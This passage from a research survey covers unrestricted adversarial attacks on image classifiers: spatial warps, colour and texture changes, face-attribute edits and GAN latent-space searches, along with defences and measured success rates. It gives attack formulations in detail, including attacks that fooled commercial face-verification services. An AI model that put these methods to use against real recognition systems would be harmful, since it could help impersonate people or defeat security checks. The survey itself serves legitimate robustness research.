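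On CIFAR-10, the unlimited version fooled a network on 98% of pictures and the limited version on 89%, compared with 97% for stAdv. Aydin and colleagues left out about 15% of the test pictures because they had too little colour. Converting every input to greyscale should undo the attack almost completely, because the attack leaves brightness unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 94% to 86%.

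Aydin and colleagues then asked 77 people whether two pictures were the same, with no time limit. The participants answered "same" for 87% of identical pairs, 78% of colour-warped pictures and 51% of stAdv pictures. Participants in *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), who could zoom in and had 100 seconds per picture, detected stAdv more often, identifying more than 90% of its pictures as altered. They judged 89% of the pictures from SSTA's own attack, which warps only the main object, to be unmodified.

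These results are consistent with the 47% that Xiao and colleagues reported. A slightly bent picture can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original when a viewer has time to compare them. The warps may also have differed in strength, because stAdv sets no fixed limit on how far a picture may bend.

### Why a warp needs a hard limit

A success rate near 100% shows that warps can fool a network, but not how much warping the network can withstand. stAdv may bend a difficult picture further than an easy one, and the smoothness penalty discourages this but doesn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues found that stAdv succeeded on 100% of pictures against all five networks they tested, including two transformers, so the test could not rank the networks. Robust accuracy has a clear meaning only when every network faces the same set of allowed changes.

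The penalty has two further problems as a measure of distortion. Zhang and colleagues point out that the best weight τ may differ between datasets, which leaves the size of the distortion unclear. Xiao and colleagues searched over weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 in some experiments. The penalty also doesn't reflect how far pixels move if they all move together, so shifting a whole picture by five pixels gives a penalty of zero.

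Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, limit each pixel's displacement to 1% of the image's width, or about 0.3 pixels for CIFAR-10. Their attack applies PGD to the flow field, the set of all pixel displacements, and after each step shortens any displacement that exceeds the limit. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 96% to 0.1%, and that of a network trained against pixel noise from 86% to 46%. Gradients work well in this search, unlike in the search over rotations and shifts.

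Limiting how far each pixel can move does not keep a warp smooth. With a limit of 0.3 pixels, two neighbours can still move 0.6 pixels apart. Zhang and Wang observed that pictures looked less like the originals as the limit approached one pixel. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the typical difference between neighbouring displacements, and use this rule to find one *universal* flow field that fools a network on many pictures. They settled on a limit of 0.1 because larger values visibly bent straight lines.

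| Attack | What it warps | Limit on the warp |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv | The whole picture | None, only a penalty on uneven displacement |
| ADef | The whole picture | No pixel moves more than 3 pixels, checked afterwards |
| Zhang and Wang | The whole picture | No pixel moves more than 1% of the picture's width |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many pictures with one flow field | Neighbouring displacements typically differ by at most 0.1 |
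| Chroma-shift, limited version | The two colour channels | Less than 1 pixel horizontally and vertically |
| SSTA | The main object | A small budget, adjusted during the search |

### Do these attacks leave shapes alone?

Based on their inspection of attacked pictures, Sun and colleagues claim that flow attacks produce "local permutations" of pixels and do not transform an object's shape, whatever the weight on smoothness. They suggest this is because networks are already so sensitive where colours change sharply that local changes are enough, and because nothing in the loss describes a change of shape, such as the equation for a rotation.

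The attack mixes neighbouring values along edges, so "permutation" is not quite the right word. A permutation would rearrange the existing values, whereas interpolation creates new ones, such as the 0.38 in the earlier example. With a limit of 0.3 of a pixel, two neighbours also cannot swap places.

For photographs, the rest of the claim is roughly right, since a displacement of 0.6 of a pixel hardly alters the outline of an object in a picture 299 pixels wide. But on MNIST's pictures of digits, which are 28 pixels wide, ADef's largest displacements averaged more than one pixel. Alaifari and colleagues noticed that some digits had taken on features of the wrong class, such as a 4 whose top had curved towards the shape of a 9. A large enough warp could change the correct label as well as the prediction.

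Broader warps can also change the predicted class. Alaifari and colleagues repeated the ImageNet attack with progressively wider smoothing, which forces whole regions to move together. With the widest filter, ADef still succeeded on 68% of pictures within the three-pixel limit, compared with 99% without smoothing. Flow fields can represent rotations and shifts too, so most warps are probably local because the search stops at the smallest change that fools the network.

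### Training against warps

Zhang and Wang also used their attack for adversarial training, both alone and together with pixel noise. In the joint version, the attacker bends the picture and then adds noise δ to the result, so the network learns to lower the average of

max L(θ, T(x, ω) + δ, y)

where T(x, ω) is the picture x warped by the flow field ω, and the maximum runs over all warps and noise within their limits. Each step of the attack updates the flow field first and then computes the noise for the newly warped picture. Updating both at once gave much weaker networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with multi-step attacks:

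| Training | Unaltered | Pixel noise | Warp | Warp and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Pixel noise | 86% | 45% | 46% | 12% |
| Warps | 91% | 19% | 71% | 13% |
| Joint | 76% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Training against noise partly protects a model from warps, and training against warps protects it from noise to a lesser extent. Some overlap is expected because a warp also changes pixel values. Training on both together more than doubled accuracy under the combined attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 76% and protected less well against pure warps than training on warps alone.

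Zhang and Wang report higher accuracy for a version that needs less compute because it trains with single-step attacks: 92% on unaltered pictures, 64% under noise and 68% under warps. These figures probably overstate its robustness, since accuracy under noise fell from 64% to 53% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 20.

On MNIST, training against warps has worked less well than training against noise. ADef fooled 54% and 45% of the time two networks trained on its own warps, but only 7% and 20% of the time two trained with PGD. Using a different attack, Sun and colleagues found that a PGD-trained MNIST network averaged 38% accuracy across several strengths of warp, compared with 28% for one trained on warps combined with rotations, shifts and scaling. On CIFAR-10, spatial training did better, with 84% accuracy compared with 72% for PGD. ADef may give a network weaker training examples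 than PGD because it stops as soon as the label changes, while PGD goes on raising the loss. That would not explain Sun and colleagues' MNIST result, because they trained with a PGD-style spatial attack.

Researchers still test defences against stAdv. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared nine defences, seven of which were trained on several attacks, including stAdv. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 network, those seven had between 3% and 41% accuracy under stAdv, while the two that were not trained on it had 4% and 0%. The paper's own method, which first predicts the type of attack and then sends the picture through a matching part of the network, had the highest accuracy, but training on the average of the losses from all the attacks did almost as well. The best results were 22% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 12% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

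The 41% and the 71% that Zhang and Wang reported earlier come from different networks and different rules for the warp, so the drop does not mean that defences have become worse. Xie and colleagues also ran stAdv for only ten steps, compared with 100 for their pixel-noise attacks, so a longer search might lower their figures further.

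## How do changes of colour, texture and attributes fool a classifier?

A red car painted green is still a car. Colour attacks exploit this by leaving every outline in place and changing the colours, often by far more than an Lp budget allows. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) introduced a very simple version in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, based on the "shape bias" that psychologists have found in people, who name objects more by shape than by colour.

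### Shifting hue and saturation

The attack rewrites the red, green and blue values of each pixel as a hue (the position on the colour wheel), a saturation (how vivid the colour is) and a "value" (the largest of the three numbers). It then shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount h and the saturation by the same amount s. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1:

H′ = (H + h) mod 1

S′ = S + s, cut off at 0 and 1

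V′ = V

For example, rotating the hue of a red pixel, (200, 50, 50), by 120° makes it green, (50, 200, 50). Its value and saturation stay the same, but the red and green channels each change by 150/255, about 19 times a budget of 8/255.

The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of a hue shift h and a saturation shift s, and stops when the classifier's prediction changes, so it needs only the classifier's outputs. The range for s starts at zero and widens with each try, because a large change in saturation makes a picture grey or garish. Every pixel gets the same shifts, because shifting each pixel separately would leave visible noise.

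On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a common convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first try, which changes only the hue, fooled the network on just over 14% of pictures, so most of the drop came from searching for a harmful colour. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ noise was only slightly more accurate under the attack, at 8.4%. Training VGG16 on copies with randomly shifted colours raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but Hosseini and Poovendran expected it to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes.

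### One colour function for the whole picture

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) allow more varied colour changes but limit their size. Their attack, ReColorAdv, applies one function to the colour of every pixel. It might turn all reds slightly orange and all blues slightly green, but pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards. This preserves edges and shading, so each colour can change further than in a pixel-noise attack before people notice.

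ReColorAdv defines f on a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 colours and interpolates between them. The colours are in CIELUV, a colour space that separates brightness from colour and in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. The attack uses PGD to minimise

L_adv + λ · L_smooth

Both terms work much as in stAdv, except that the attack can aim for any wrong class and the smoothness penalty compares neighbouring colours instead of neighbouring pixels. A hard limit also keeps each colour from shifting by more than 6% of the scale along any axis. The grid is coarser for brightness because a finer one sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

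The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under ReColorAdv and under L∞ noise of 8/255. TRADES is a refined form of adversarial training against noise, here applied to a larger network:

| Training | Unaltered | ReColorAdv | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 3% | 0% |
| ReColorAdv | 89% | 46% | 6% |
| Pixel noise | 85% | 51% | 31% |
| TRADES | 84% | 59% | 54% |

Training against noise protected the networks from ReColorAdv better than training on ReColorAdv itself. This seems to conflict with the 8.4% that Hosseini and Poovendran measured, but their attack allows much larger colour changes. In RGB, Laidlaw and Feizi limit the change to about 25/255 per channel, three times the noise budget, whereas a hue shift can change a channel by 150/255 or more. Training against noise therefore seems to help against moderate colour changes but fail against large ones.

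### Which colours look natural?

A large change of colour can still look natural if it suits the object. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network receives the lightness of the picture and some *hints*, which are small patches of colour, and fills in the remaining colour. The paper's attack, cAdv, uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier returns a class the attacker chose.

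To make the result plausible, cAdv keeps the original colours wherever the colouring network predicts them with little uncertainty. For example, a road is nearly always grey, but an umbrella could be almost any colour. The attack divides the picture into eight groups of similar colours, measures the network's uncertainty for each, and takes 50 hints from the original colours of the four groups with the lowest uncertainty.

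cAdv reached the chosen class on more than 99% of ImageNet pictures for each of three undefended networks. By comparison, Bhattad and colleagues measured only 1.2% for the hue and saturation shift when they chose the wrong class in advance. They also showed pictures made against ResNet-50 to two versions of a larger network, ResNet-152. cAdv fooled the ordinary version on 14% of pictures and the adversarially trained one on 12.5%. The low second figure says little for the defence, because most of the pictures failed to transfer even to the undefended network.

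*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours images using a fixed rule for which colours are acceptable. A segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a type of object or surface, finds four kinds of region where people would notice odd colours. Regions labelled as a person, including skin, keep their colour. Vegetation must stay between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue. Other regions, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. The attack leaves lightness unchanged and tries random colours within these limits, making larger changes in later tries.

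ColorFool fooled ResNet-50 on 92% of ImageNet pictures. Removing its four rules raised this only to 95%. On CIFAR-10, Shamsabadi and colleagues also attacked a network that combined adversarial training against L∞ noise with a modified loss. A standard L∞ attack fooled this network on 50% of pictures, while ColorFool fooled it on 99.9%.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, object that this division into sensitive and insensitive regions depends on the designers' intuition. Their attack, NCF, takes its colours from real photographs instead. For each of 150 types of object or surface, it stores 20 typical colour distributions from a large collection of labelled scenes. It picks one at random for each type present in the picture, combines them in proportion to area, and recolours every pixel x:

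x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

Here μ is the picture's average colour, μ_H is the average of the target colours, and T is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the picture's colours the same spread as the target's. NCF tries 50 combinations on a substitute network, keeps the most harmful one and adjusts T slightly with gradients. It does this ten times and uses the best result. T is the same for every pixel, so NCF, like ReColorAdv, applies a single colour function to the whole picture, but without ReColorAdv's tight limit.

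NCF is designed to produce pictures that also fool classifiers other than the one they were made against. Its pictures made against ResNet-18, a small network, fooled VGG-19 72% of the time, compared with 41% for cAdv and 40% for ReColorAdv. VGG-19 also misclassified 11% of the unaltered pictures, so not all of these errors are due to the attacks. Against eleven defences, NCF succeeded on 48% of pictures on average, compared with an average error of about 16% on unaltered pictures.

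### Filters and greyscale

Many defences clean a picture before the classifier receives it. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, which removes some pixel noise. It does much less against recolouring, which changes large areas smoothly. Yuan and colleagues made pictures against one network, Inception-v3, and showed them to VGG-19, with these error rates:

| Pictures | No defence | JPEG | Greyscale |
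|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11% | 17% | 27% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 46% | 53% | 34% |
| ReColorAdv | 20% | 27% | 34% |
| cAdv | 23% | 31% | 28% |
| ColorFool | 32% | 42% | 31% |
| NCF | 58% | 63% | 38% |

JPEG compression increased the error rate in every row. Converting to greyscale removed most of the attacks' effect but raised the error on unaltered pictures from 11% to 27%. On greyscale pictures, cAdv added only one percentage point to that error and ColorFool added four, as one would expect from attacks that don't change lightness. The hue shift added seven points because it preserves "value", which is not the same as lightness. The red pixel (200, 50, 50) and the green one (50, 200, 50) have equal value, but the green one looks brighter and becomes a lighter grey.

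Converting images to greyscale does not protect a classifier from an attacker who knows about the conversion. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 network on greyscale images, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered images only from 92% to 88%. ReColorAdv reduced the network's accuracy to 4%, because the attack can change brightness as well as colour.

### Adding a texture

The second attack by Bhattad and colleagues, tAdv, adds a faint texture from another picture. It is based on style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. A separate network computes *feature maps*, which record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each position. Multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products measures how often two patterns occur together, but not where. A table of these sums describes a picture's texture without its layout.

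tAdv changes the pixels to reduce

α · L_texture + β · L_class

where L_texture is the difference between the two pictures' tables and L_class is the classifier's loss for the chosen wrong class. The texture term gets most of the weight. Two choices keep the picture from turning into a painting: the texture comes from the picture of the wrong class that most resembles the original, and the search stops after a few steps.

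tAdv reached the chosen class on 98% to nearly 100% of pictures for the three undefended networks. In its standard setting, it fooled the ordinary ResNet-152 on 11% of pictures and the adversarially trained one on 2%. Adversarial training thus reduced the effect of texture changes much more than that of colour changes, possibly because the added texture consists of fine detail, like the noise the network had trained on.

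### Editing the attributes of a face

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) changes attributes such as hair colour, glasses or a smile. It mainly targets face verification, in which a network determines whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker tries to edit a photograph of one person so that the network matches it to a photograph of somebody else.

A generative network first produces a version of the face with one attribute changed, such as blonde hair instead of black. The attack then blends the internal feature maps of the original, f, and of the edited version, f_new:

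f* = β · f + (1 − β) · f_new

β contains a separate number between 0 and 1 for every entry in the feature map, and the generative network turns f* back into a picture. The attack chooses β to bring the face close to the target person in the verification network's measure of identity, with a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring entries. Because each entry lies between those of two realistic faces, the result should look like a mixture of the two.

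The attack succeeded for every face in the main test, at a threshold where the verifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of strangers. Qiu and colleagues made 17 versions of each face, one per attribute, and counted the attack as successful if any version fooled the verifier. When they used a single number to blend the attributes themselves, the success rate fell to 0.08%, so dyed hair alone would almost never make one person pass for another. Most of the attack's success comes from the thousands of small adjustments in β, which the change of hair colour helps to disguise.

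The pictures also fooled Face++, a commercial verification service, 68% of the time without any trial queries, compared with 56% for the best pixel-noise attack. An adversarially trained network had 10% accuracy under the attribute attack and 47% under PGD. At a stricter threshold, changes to hair colour or skin tone succeeded more often than changes to local shapes such as the mouth or eyebrows.

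### Do classifiers depend on colour and texture?

Bhattad and colleagues found direct evidence that classifiers associate colours with classes. In one experiment, they let the attack alter the colouring network, with no hints to keep the colours realistic. To get an image classified as a golf cart, the attack tinted the whole picture green, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. To get a car classified as a tench, a freshwater fish, it made the road blue.

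The best-known evidence that texture can fool a classifier is a 2018 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat covered in the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks mostly named the object the texture came from, while people named the one the shape came from.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the design of that experiment. The added "texture" also carried colour and pieces of the second object's outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 pictures and compared 20 people with several networks. After the texture was smoothed away, a ResNet-50 kept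 80% of its original accuracy. After each picture was cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces shuffled, which destroys local shapes, the network kept 28% and people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues chose most of the pictures from those a ResNet-50 labelled most confidently, so the test probably overstates that network's performance.

These results show that a network can often classify images correctly without texture, but a misleading texture may still cause errors. Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale network lost only four percentage points of accuracy, so colour is rarely essential on CIFAR-10, but a wrong colour can still make the wrong class more likely. An attacker also picks the most damaging of many colours for each image, whereas a test that removes colour makes the same change to every image.

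Unfamiliar colours may add to the problem. cAdv produces patches where the colour changes but the brightness does not. Bhattad and colleagues point out that the two usually change together at edges in natural pictures, and suggest that classifiers have hardly ever seen such patches in training. A wider choice of colours also helps the attacker. When Yuan and colleagues emptied NCF's colour library, so that it could only make small adjustments to the original colours, its success rate against VGG-19 fell from 58% to 19%.

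### When colour is part of the class

If the red pixel in the earlier example belongs to a traffic light instead of a car, turning it green changes "stop" to "go", so the classifier should change its answer.

The assumption that changing an object's colour does not change its class is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include ships, dogs and lorries. It is weaker for ImageNet, which separates red foxes from grey foxes and lemons from oranges. Fazlija and colleagues illustrate six attacks with a picture of a green lizard, whose class is partly defined by colour.

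Rules that keep colours plausible do not solve this problem. ColorFool protects people, plants, sky and water but allows any colour on a lemon. NCF's library groups all animals together, so a red fox can take on colours that are natural for a grey one. The evaluations of both methods used an automatic image-quality score, which would not detect such a change. In some of their reported successes on ImageNet, the classifier may therefore have correctly labelled what the changed picture shows, and only human labels could show how often this happened.

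Training a network to ignore hue is a sensible defence for classifying cars, but it would be dangerous for traffic lights, where colour determines the meaning. It could also harm medical classifiers, which relied more on colour in tests by Burgert and colleagues than classifiers of everyday photographs or satellite images did.

### Recent tests and newer models

Fazlija and colleagues reran three of these attacks on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ noise of 4/255, using only pictures that the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The hue and saturation shift fooled it on 14% of these pictures, cAdv on 31% and NCF on 92%. The NCF rate is about the same as Yuan and colleagues reported for most undefended networks they attacked directly, so noise training gave little or no protection against NCF.

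*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) says that unrestricted attacks are still difficult to use in a black-box setting, and cites one method that needs hundreds of thousands of queries. This is fair for attacks that use a generative network to reach a chosen class. But the 2018 hue-shift attack, which aims only for any wrong answer, needed at most 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10.

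Vision transformers are also vulnerable. Three of them misclassified 33% to 55% of the pictures that NCF had altered to fool ResNet-18, compared with 6% to 14% of unaltered pictures. Newer training methods make networks less dependent on a single kind of information. In the shuffling test, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy instead of 28%, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network, kept 65%, though that test involves no attacker. None of these studies measured how often a large multimodal model misnames a recoloured object.

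## How can a generative network be searched for images that a classifier gets wrong?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. As both improve, the generated pictures become more realistic. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels may have a code of only 64 numbers, and a small change to the code often alters something meaningful, such as the thickness of a stroke. An attacker can therefore search the latent space, the set of possible codes, for realistic pictures that a classifier gets wrong, instead of changing pixel values directly.

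### Making a picture from scratch

Song and colleagues, whose definition requires no original picture, used a generator that takes a class as well as a code. Given a code z and the class "3", it draws a 3. An *auxiliary classifier*, trained together with the generator, predicts the class of each picture. The attack keeps the intended class y_source fixed and adjusts z to minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁ · L₁ + λ₂ · L₂

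L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source))

Here g is the generator, f(y | x) is the attacked classifier's confidence that picture x belongs to class y, and c(y | x) is the auxiliary classifier's. L₀ falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. L₁ keeps the m numbers of the code near a random starting code z⁰. With ε = 0.1, moving an entry from 0.50 to 0.58 adds nothing to the sum, but moving it to 0.75 adds 0.15. Without this term, the search might produce the same picture every time. L₂ is low as long as the auxiliary classifier assigns the picture to the intended class. The attack takes 100 to 500 gradient steps, and if the attacked classifier doesn't return the wrong class by then, the attack starts again from a new random code.

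Song and colleagues used the auxiliary classifier term only for photographs of house numbers and faces. In all their attacks on MNIST, they set its weight λ₂ to zero, so the generator alone had to keep each digit in its class.

A variant adds a little noise to the generated picture:

x = g(z, y_source) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The attack adjusts τ, which has one entry per pixel value, together with the generator's input z, and adds ε_attack · tanh(τ) to the generated image. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, this noise changes no pixel value by more than ε_attack, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. If the generator could only return stored test images, this variant would be much like PGD.

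### Five workers and a majority vote

Song and colleagues paid five online workers to label each picture and used the majority vote as its oracle label. Workers could choose one of the classes, or "N/A" if the picture did not look legitimate or did not fit any class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known labels. The generated pictures were less clear, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them.

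The main test used two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, the first by Raghunathan and colleagues and the second by Wong and Kolter. For each classifier, the attack made 1,000 misclassified pictures of each digit. The workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the pictures made against the first classifier and 88.8% of those made against the second. The certificates guarantee that attacks limited to ε = 0.1 can succeed on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of pictures, respectively. Only 48% and 57% of the intended 1s passed the vote, compared with over 96% of the 8s.

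Song and colleagues point out that these results do not refute the certificates, because the generated pictures lie outside the certified distance. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, also attacked Wong and Kolter's classifier with a GAN. They compared ten of their pictures with the whole training set, and the nearest match was 0.838 away in L∞.

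The percentages also measure different things, since the 5.8% is a share of all dataset pictures and the 88.8% is a share of generated pictures that had already fooled the classifier. The 88.8% measures how often the generator drew the right digit in those pictures, not how often a random starting code leads to a successful attack.

An attacker could also get past the certificates by adding more noise with PGD, which needed budgets of 0.31 and 0.2 to reach similar success rates. The noisy pictures were less convincing than the generated ones. When workers saw an attacked picture beside a real one, they picked out the noisy picture 93% and 88% of the time, and the generated picture 77% and 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were still recognisably artificial.

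Song and colleagues also attacked networks that had undergone adversarial training against pixel noise, this time aiming for a chosen wrong class:

| Data | PGD | Generated | Generated, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Faces, male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column gives the success rate of attacks that stay within a pixel budget and succeed if the classifier predicts any wrong class, so it shows how robust the networks are to noise but is not a fair comparison between attacks.

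The images made against the MNIST network transferred only moderately. Two undefended networks correctly labelled 93% and 95% of the images that the workers had confirmed, and the two certified classifiers correctly labelled 77% and 84%. Most of the confirmed images therefore exploited a weakness of the attacked network and were not just hard digits. Adding noise made the images transfer better, reducing the accuracy of Wong and Kolter's classifier to 63%.

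### Whose mistake is it?

The attack searches for images that the classifier assigns to a different class from the one the generator was meant to draw. The classifier may be wrong about such an image, but the generator may also have drawn the wrong thing. These generator errors are the method's main weakness, and the problem tends to grow as classifiers improve. If the classifier were perfect, every image the search found would be a generator error.

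Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to attribute the errors to the classifier. They show that, for a linear function with random, independent weights of limited size, a small change in the input moves each output less, on average, when there are few inputs and many outputs. A generator has this shape, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs, so a small change in the code should be more likely to disrupt the classifier than the generator. They admit that the assumptions are strong and that they have not proved the result for nonlinear networks. The argument also covers only typical changes, and an attacker searches for unusual ones.

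Dunn and colleagues generated images with an ordinary GAN, without any attack, and kept those that Wong and Kolter's classifier labelled differently from the intended digit. People saw the intended digit in 66% of them, so about a third of the classifier's apparent errors were generator errors.

### Retraining the generator

Searching for a new code for every picture is slow. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, instead train a generator whose normal output is adversarial. They begin with an ordinary generator, make a copy and continue training the copy to reduce

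α · H(f(G_attack(z, y)), y_target) + β · ‖G_original(z, y) + ρ − G_attack(z, y)‖₂

The first term is low when the classifier returns the wrong class. The second term keeps the copy's image close to the one the original generator makes from the same code, apart from slight random noise ρ. After training, the copy made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while the code search of Song and colleagues took at least two and a half minutes. On four MNIST networks adversarially trained with a multi-step attack, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 90% to nearly 100%, compared with 45% to 88% for the code search. These rates are accurate only if every image shows its intended class, which Dunn and colleagues consider unlikely.

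Dunn and colleagues also retrain the generator, but they keep the discriminator in place to judge realism, so the new pictures need not resemble the old ones. They add a loss that compares the classifier's score for the intended class y with its highest score for any other class:

f(x)_y − max_{c≠y} f(x)_c

When the researchers trained a generator from scratch to make realistic pictures and fool the classifier, the gradients for the two goals came to point in nearly opposite directions, because changes that fooled the classifier tended to make the pictures less realistic. They therefore started from a fully trained generator and applied the attack loss only at randomly chosen steps. Workers confirmed the intended digit in 80% of the pictures made against Wong and Kolter's classifier and in 90% of those made against an undefended network.

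Dunn and colleagues' attack can adapt to a defence because they retrain its generator after each round of defence. When they trained a classifier on pictures from Song and colleagues' attack, it soon resisted them because that attack's generator never changes. Dunn and colleagues' retrained generator again fooled the classifier on more than 80% of its pictures. That figure includes every picture the classifier did not assign to the intended class, even those where the generator failed to depict that class.

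The method also works on ImageNet, but it lowers image quality. After 40 training steps, a large public generator called BigGAN fooled a classifier more than 99% of the time. When the goal was a chosen class, a common measure of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12. Dunn and colleagues collected human labels only for the digits.

### Editing a given picture

A generator can also alter an existing picture if the attacker can find a code that reproduces it. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained an *inverter*, a network that maps a picture x back to a code I(x). Their attack looks for the nearest code that changes the prediction:

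z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(g(z)) ≠ f(x)

One search method tries thousands of random codes close to I(x), the generator's input code for the original image x, and widens the range until one of them produces an image that the classifier gets wrong. A version that starts with a wide range and narrows it was four times as fast. Neither version needs gradients, so both work on any classifier that returns a prediction.

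The results can show what a classifier relies on. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made one network classify it as a 3. In another experiment, with a classifier that distinguished churches from towers, the attack sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower. Zhao and colleagues call such changes natural for these scenes, but "tower" may be the correct label for a picture once the attack has added a tower to it.

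Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker more control by using StyleGAN, a generator with separate inputs for style and for fine random detail at each layer. In a model trained on bedrooms, the style inputs of the top layers set the camera's viewpoint, those of the middle layers the furniture, and those of the bottom layers the colours and materials. The attack changes the style inputs s, the detail inputs η, or both, in steps such as

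sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − ε · sign(∇ₛ J(F(g(sₜ, ηₜ)), y_least))

where F is the classifier, J its loss and y_least the class it considers least likely. Two to ten steps usually sufficed when any wrong class would do. To edit a real photograph, the attacker first searches for inputs that reproduce it.

Three workers labelled each of 4,800 pictures of scenes, cars and cats. The majority saw the intended class in 98.7% of the pictures with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered detail, far more than in the tests on digits. StyleGAN is a better generator, and the attack stops as soon as the classifier fails, so the pictures change little. The workers did not label the faces used to attack a male–female classifier. That attack sometimes removed a man's beard or made a woman's face more masculine, changes that are directly relevant to the label.

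Poursaeed and colleagues say that their pictures "break" a certified ImageNet defence. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 22% on pictures with altered style and to 38% on pictures with altered detail. These pictures also lie outside the certified distance, which is measured here in L2.

### Attacking with queries alone

Commercial services often return only their top answer. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, adapted an existing pixel attack, HopSkipJump, to this setting. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of Anna that a service identifies as Beth. The attack encodes both photographs, starts at Beth's code and moves towards Anna's, using queries to stay just inside the region that the classifier labels "Beth":

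minimise ‖w_Anna − w‖₂, subject to F(G(w)) = "Beth"

The success rate is 100% by design, because every intermediate picture already has the label "Beth", so the attack is judged by how much the final picture looks like Anna. Na and colleagues measured this on a classifier of 307 people using LPIPS, where lower values mean greater similarity. Their latent attack did better than the pixel version for the first several thousand queries, but after 20,000 the pixel version had the better score, 0.029 compared with 0.049. The comparison favours the latent attack because it measures the distance from the generator's copy of Anna's photograph, not from the photograph itself.

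Na and colleagues also attacked a celebrity-recognition service run by Clarifai, with the company's permission. This took about 20,000 queries, or about $20 at the price they quote. The pictures resembled their sources less closely, with an average LPIPS of 0.125 over five attempts. Na and colleagues add that a picture is sometimes unusable even when the distance between codes is small.

In 2026, *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* addressed the loss of detail when a generator redraws a photograph. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into codes and decodes them again. The attack decodes the original code z₀ and an altered code z, and adds only the difference to the photograph x₀:

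x = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

If the code doesn't change, the photograph comes back untouched, however poor the decoder is. To choose z, the attack finds a code where the answer is about to change, sends slightly varied versions to estimate the best direction, and moves along a semicircle on which no point is further from the original code than the current one. The table gives the average LPIPS on face identification:

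| Queries | HopSkipJump on pixels | Na and colleagues | Autoencoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.287 | 0.119 | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.003 |

The figures for the two older attacks are identical to those published in 2022, so the three attacks may not have been tested on the same network and photographs. On male–female classification, the new attack was worse than the GAN attack at 1,000 queries (0.111 compared with 0.052) and better from 3,000 onwards.

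The autoencoder attack is also more restricted than its predecessors, because its output is the original photograph plus a small, smooth change. The output therefore has few of the generator's errors. When any wrong label counted as success, the average change needed to fool an ImageNet network had an L2 norm of 2.4 after 10,000 queries, about half that of HopSkipJump.

### Are these simply generalisation errors?

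Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic pictures occupy only a thin region among them, which researchers call the data *manifold*. An adversarial example on the manifold could have appeared in an ordinary test set, so it may just be a generalisation error, a mistake on a normal picture that the network did not see in training.

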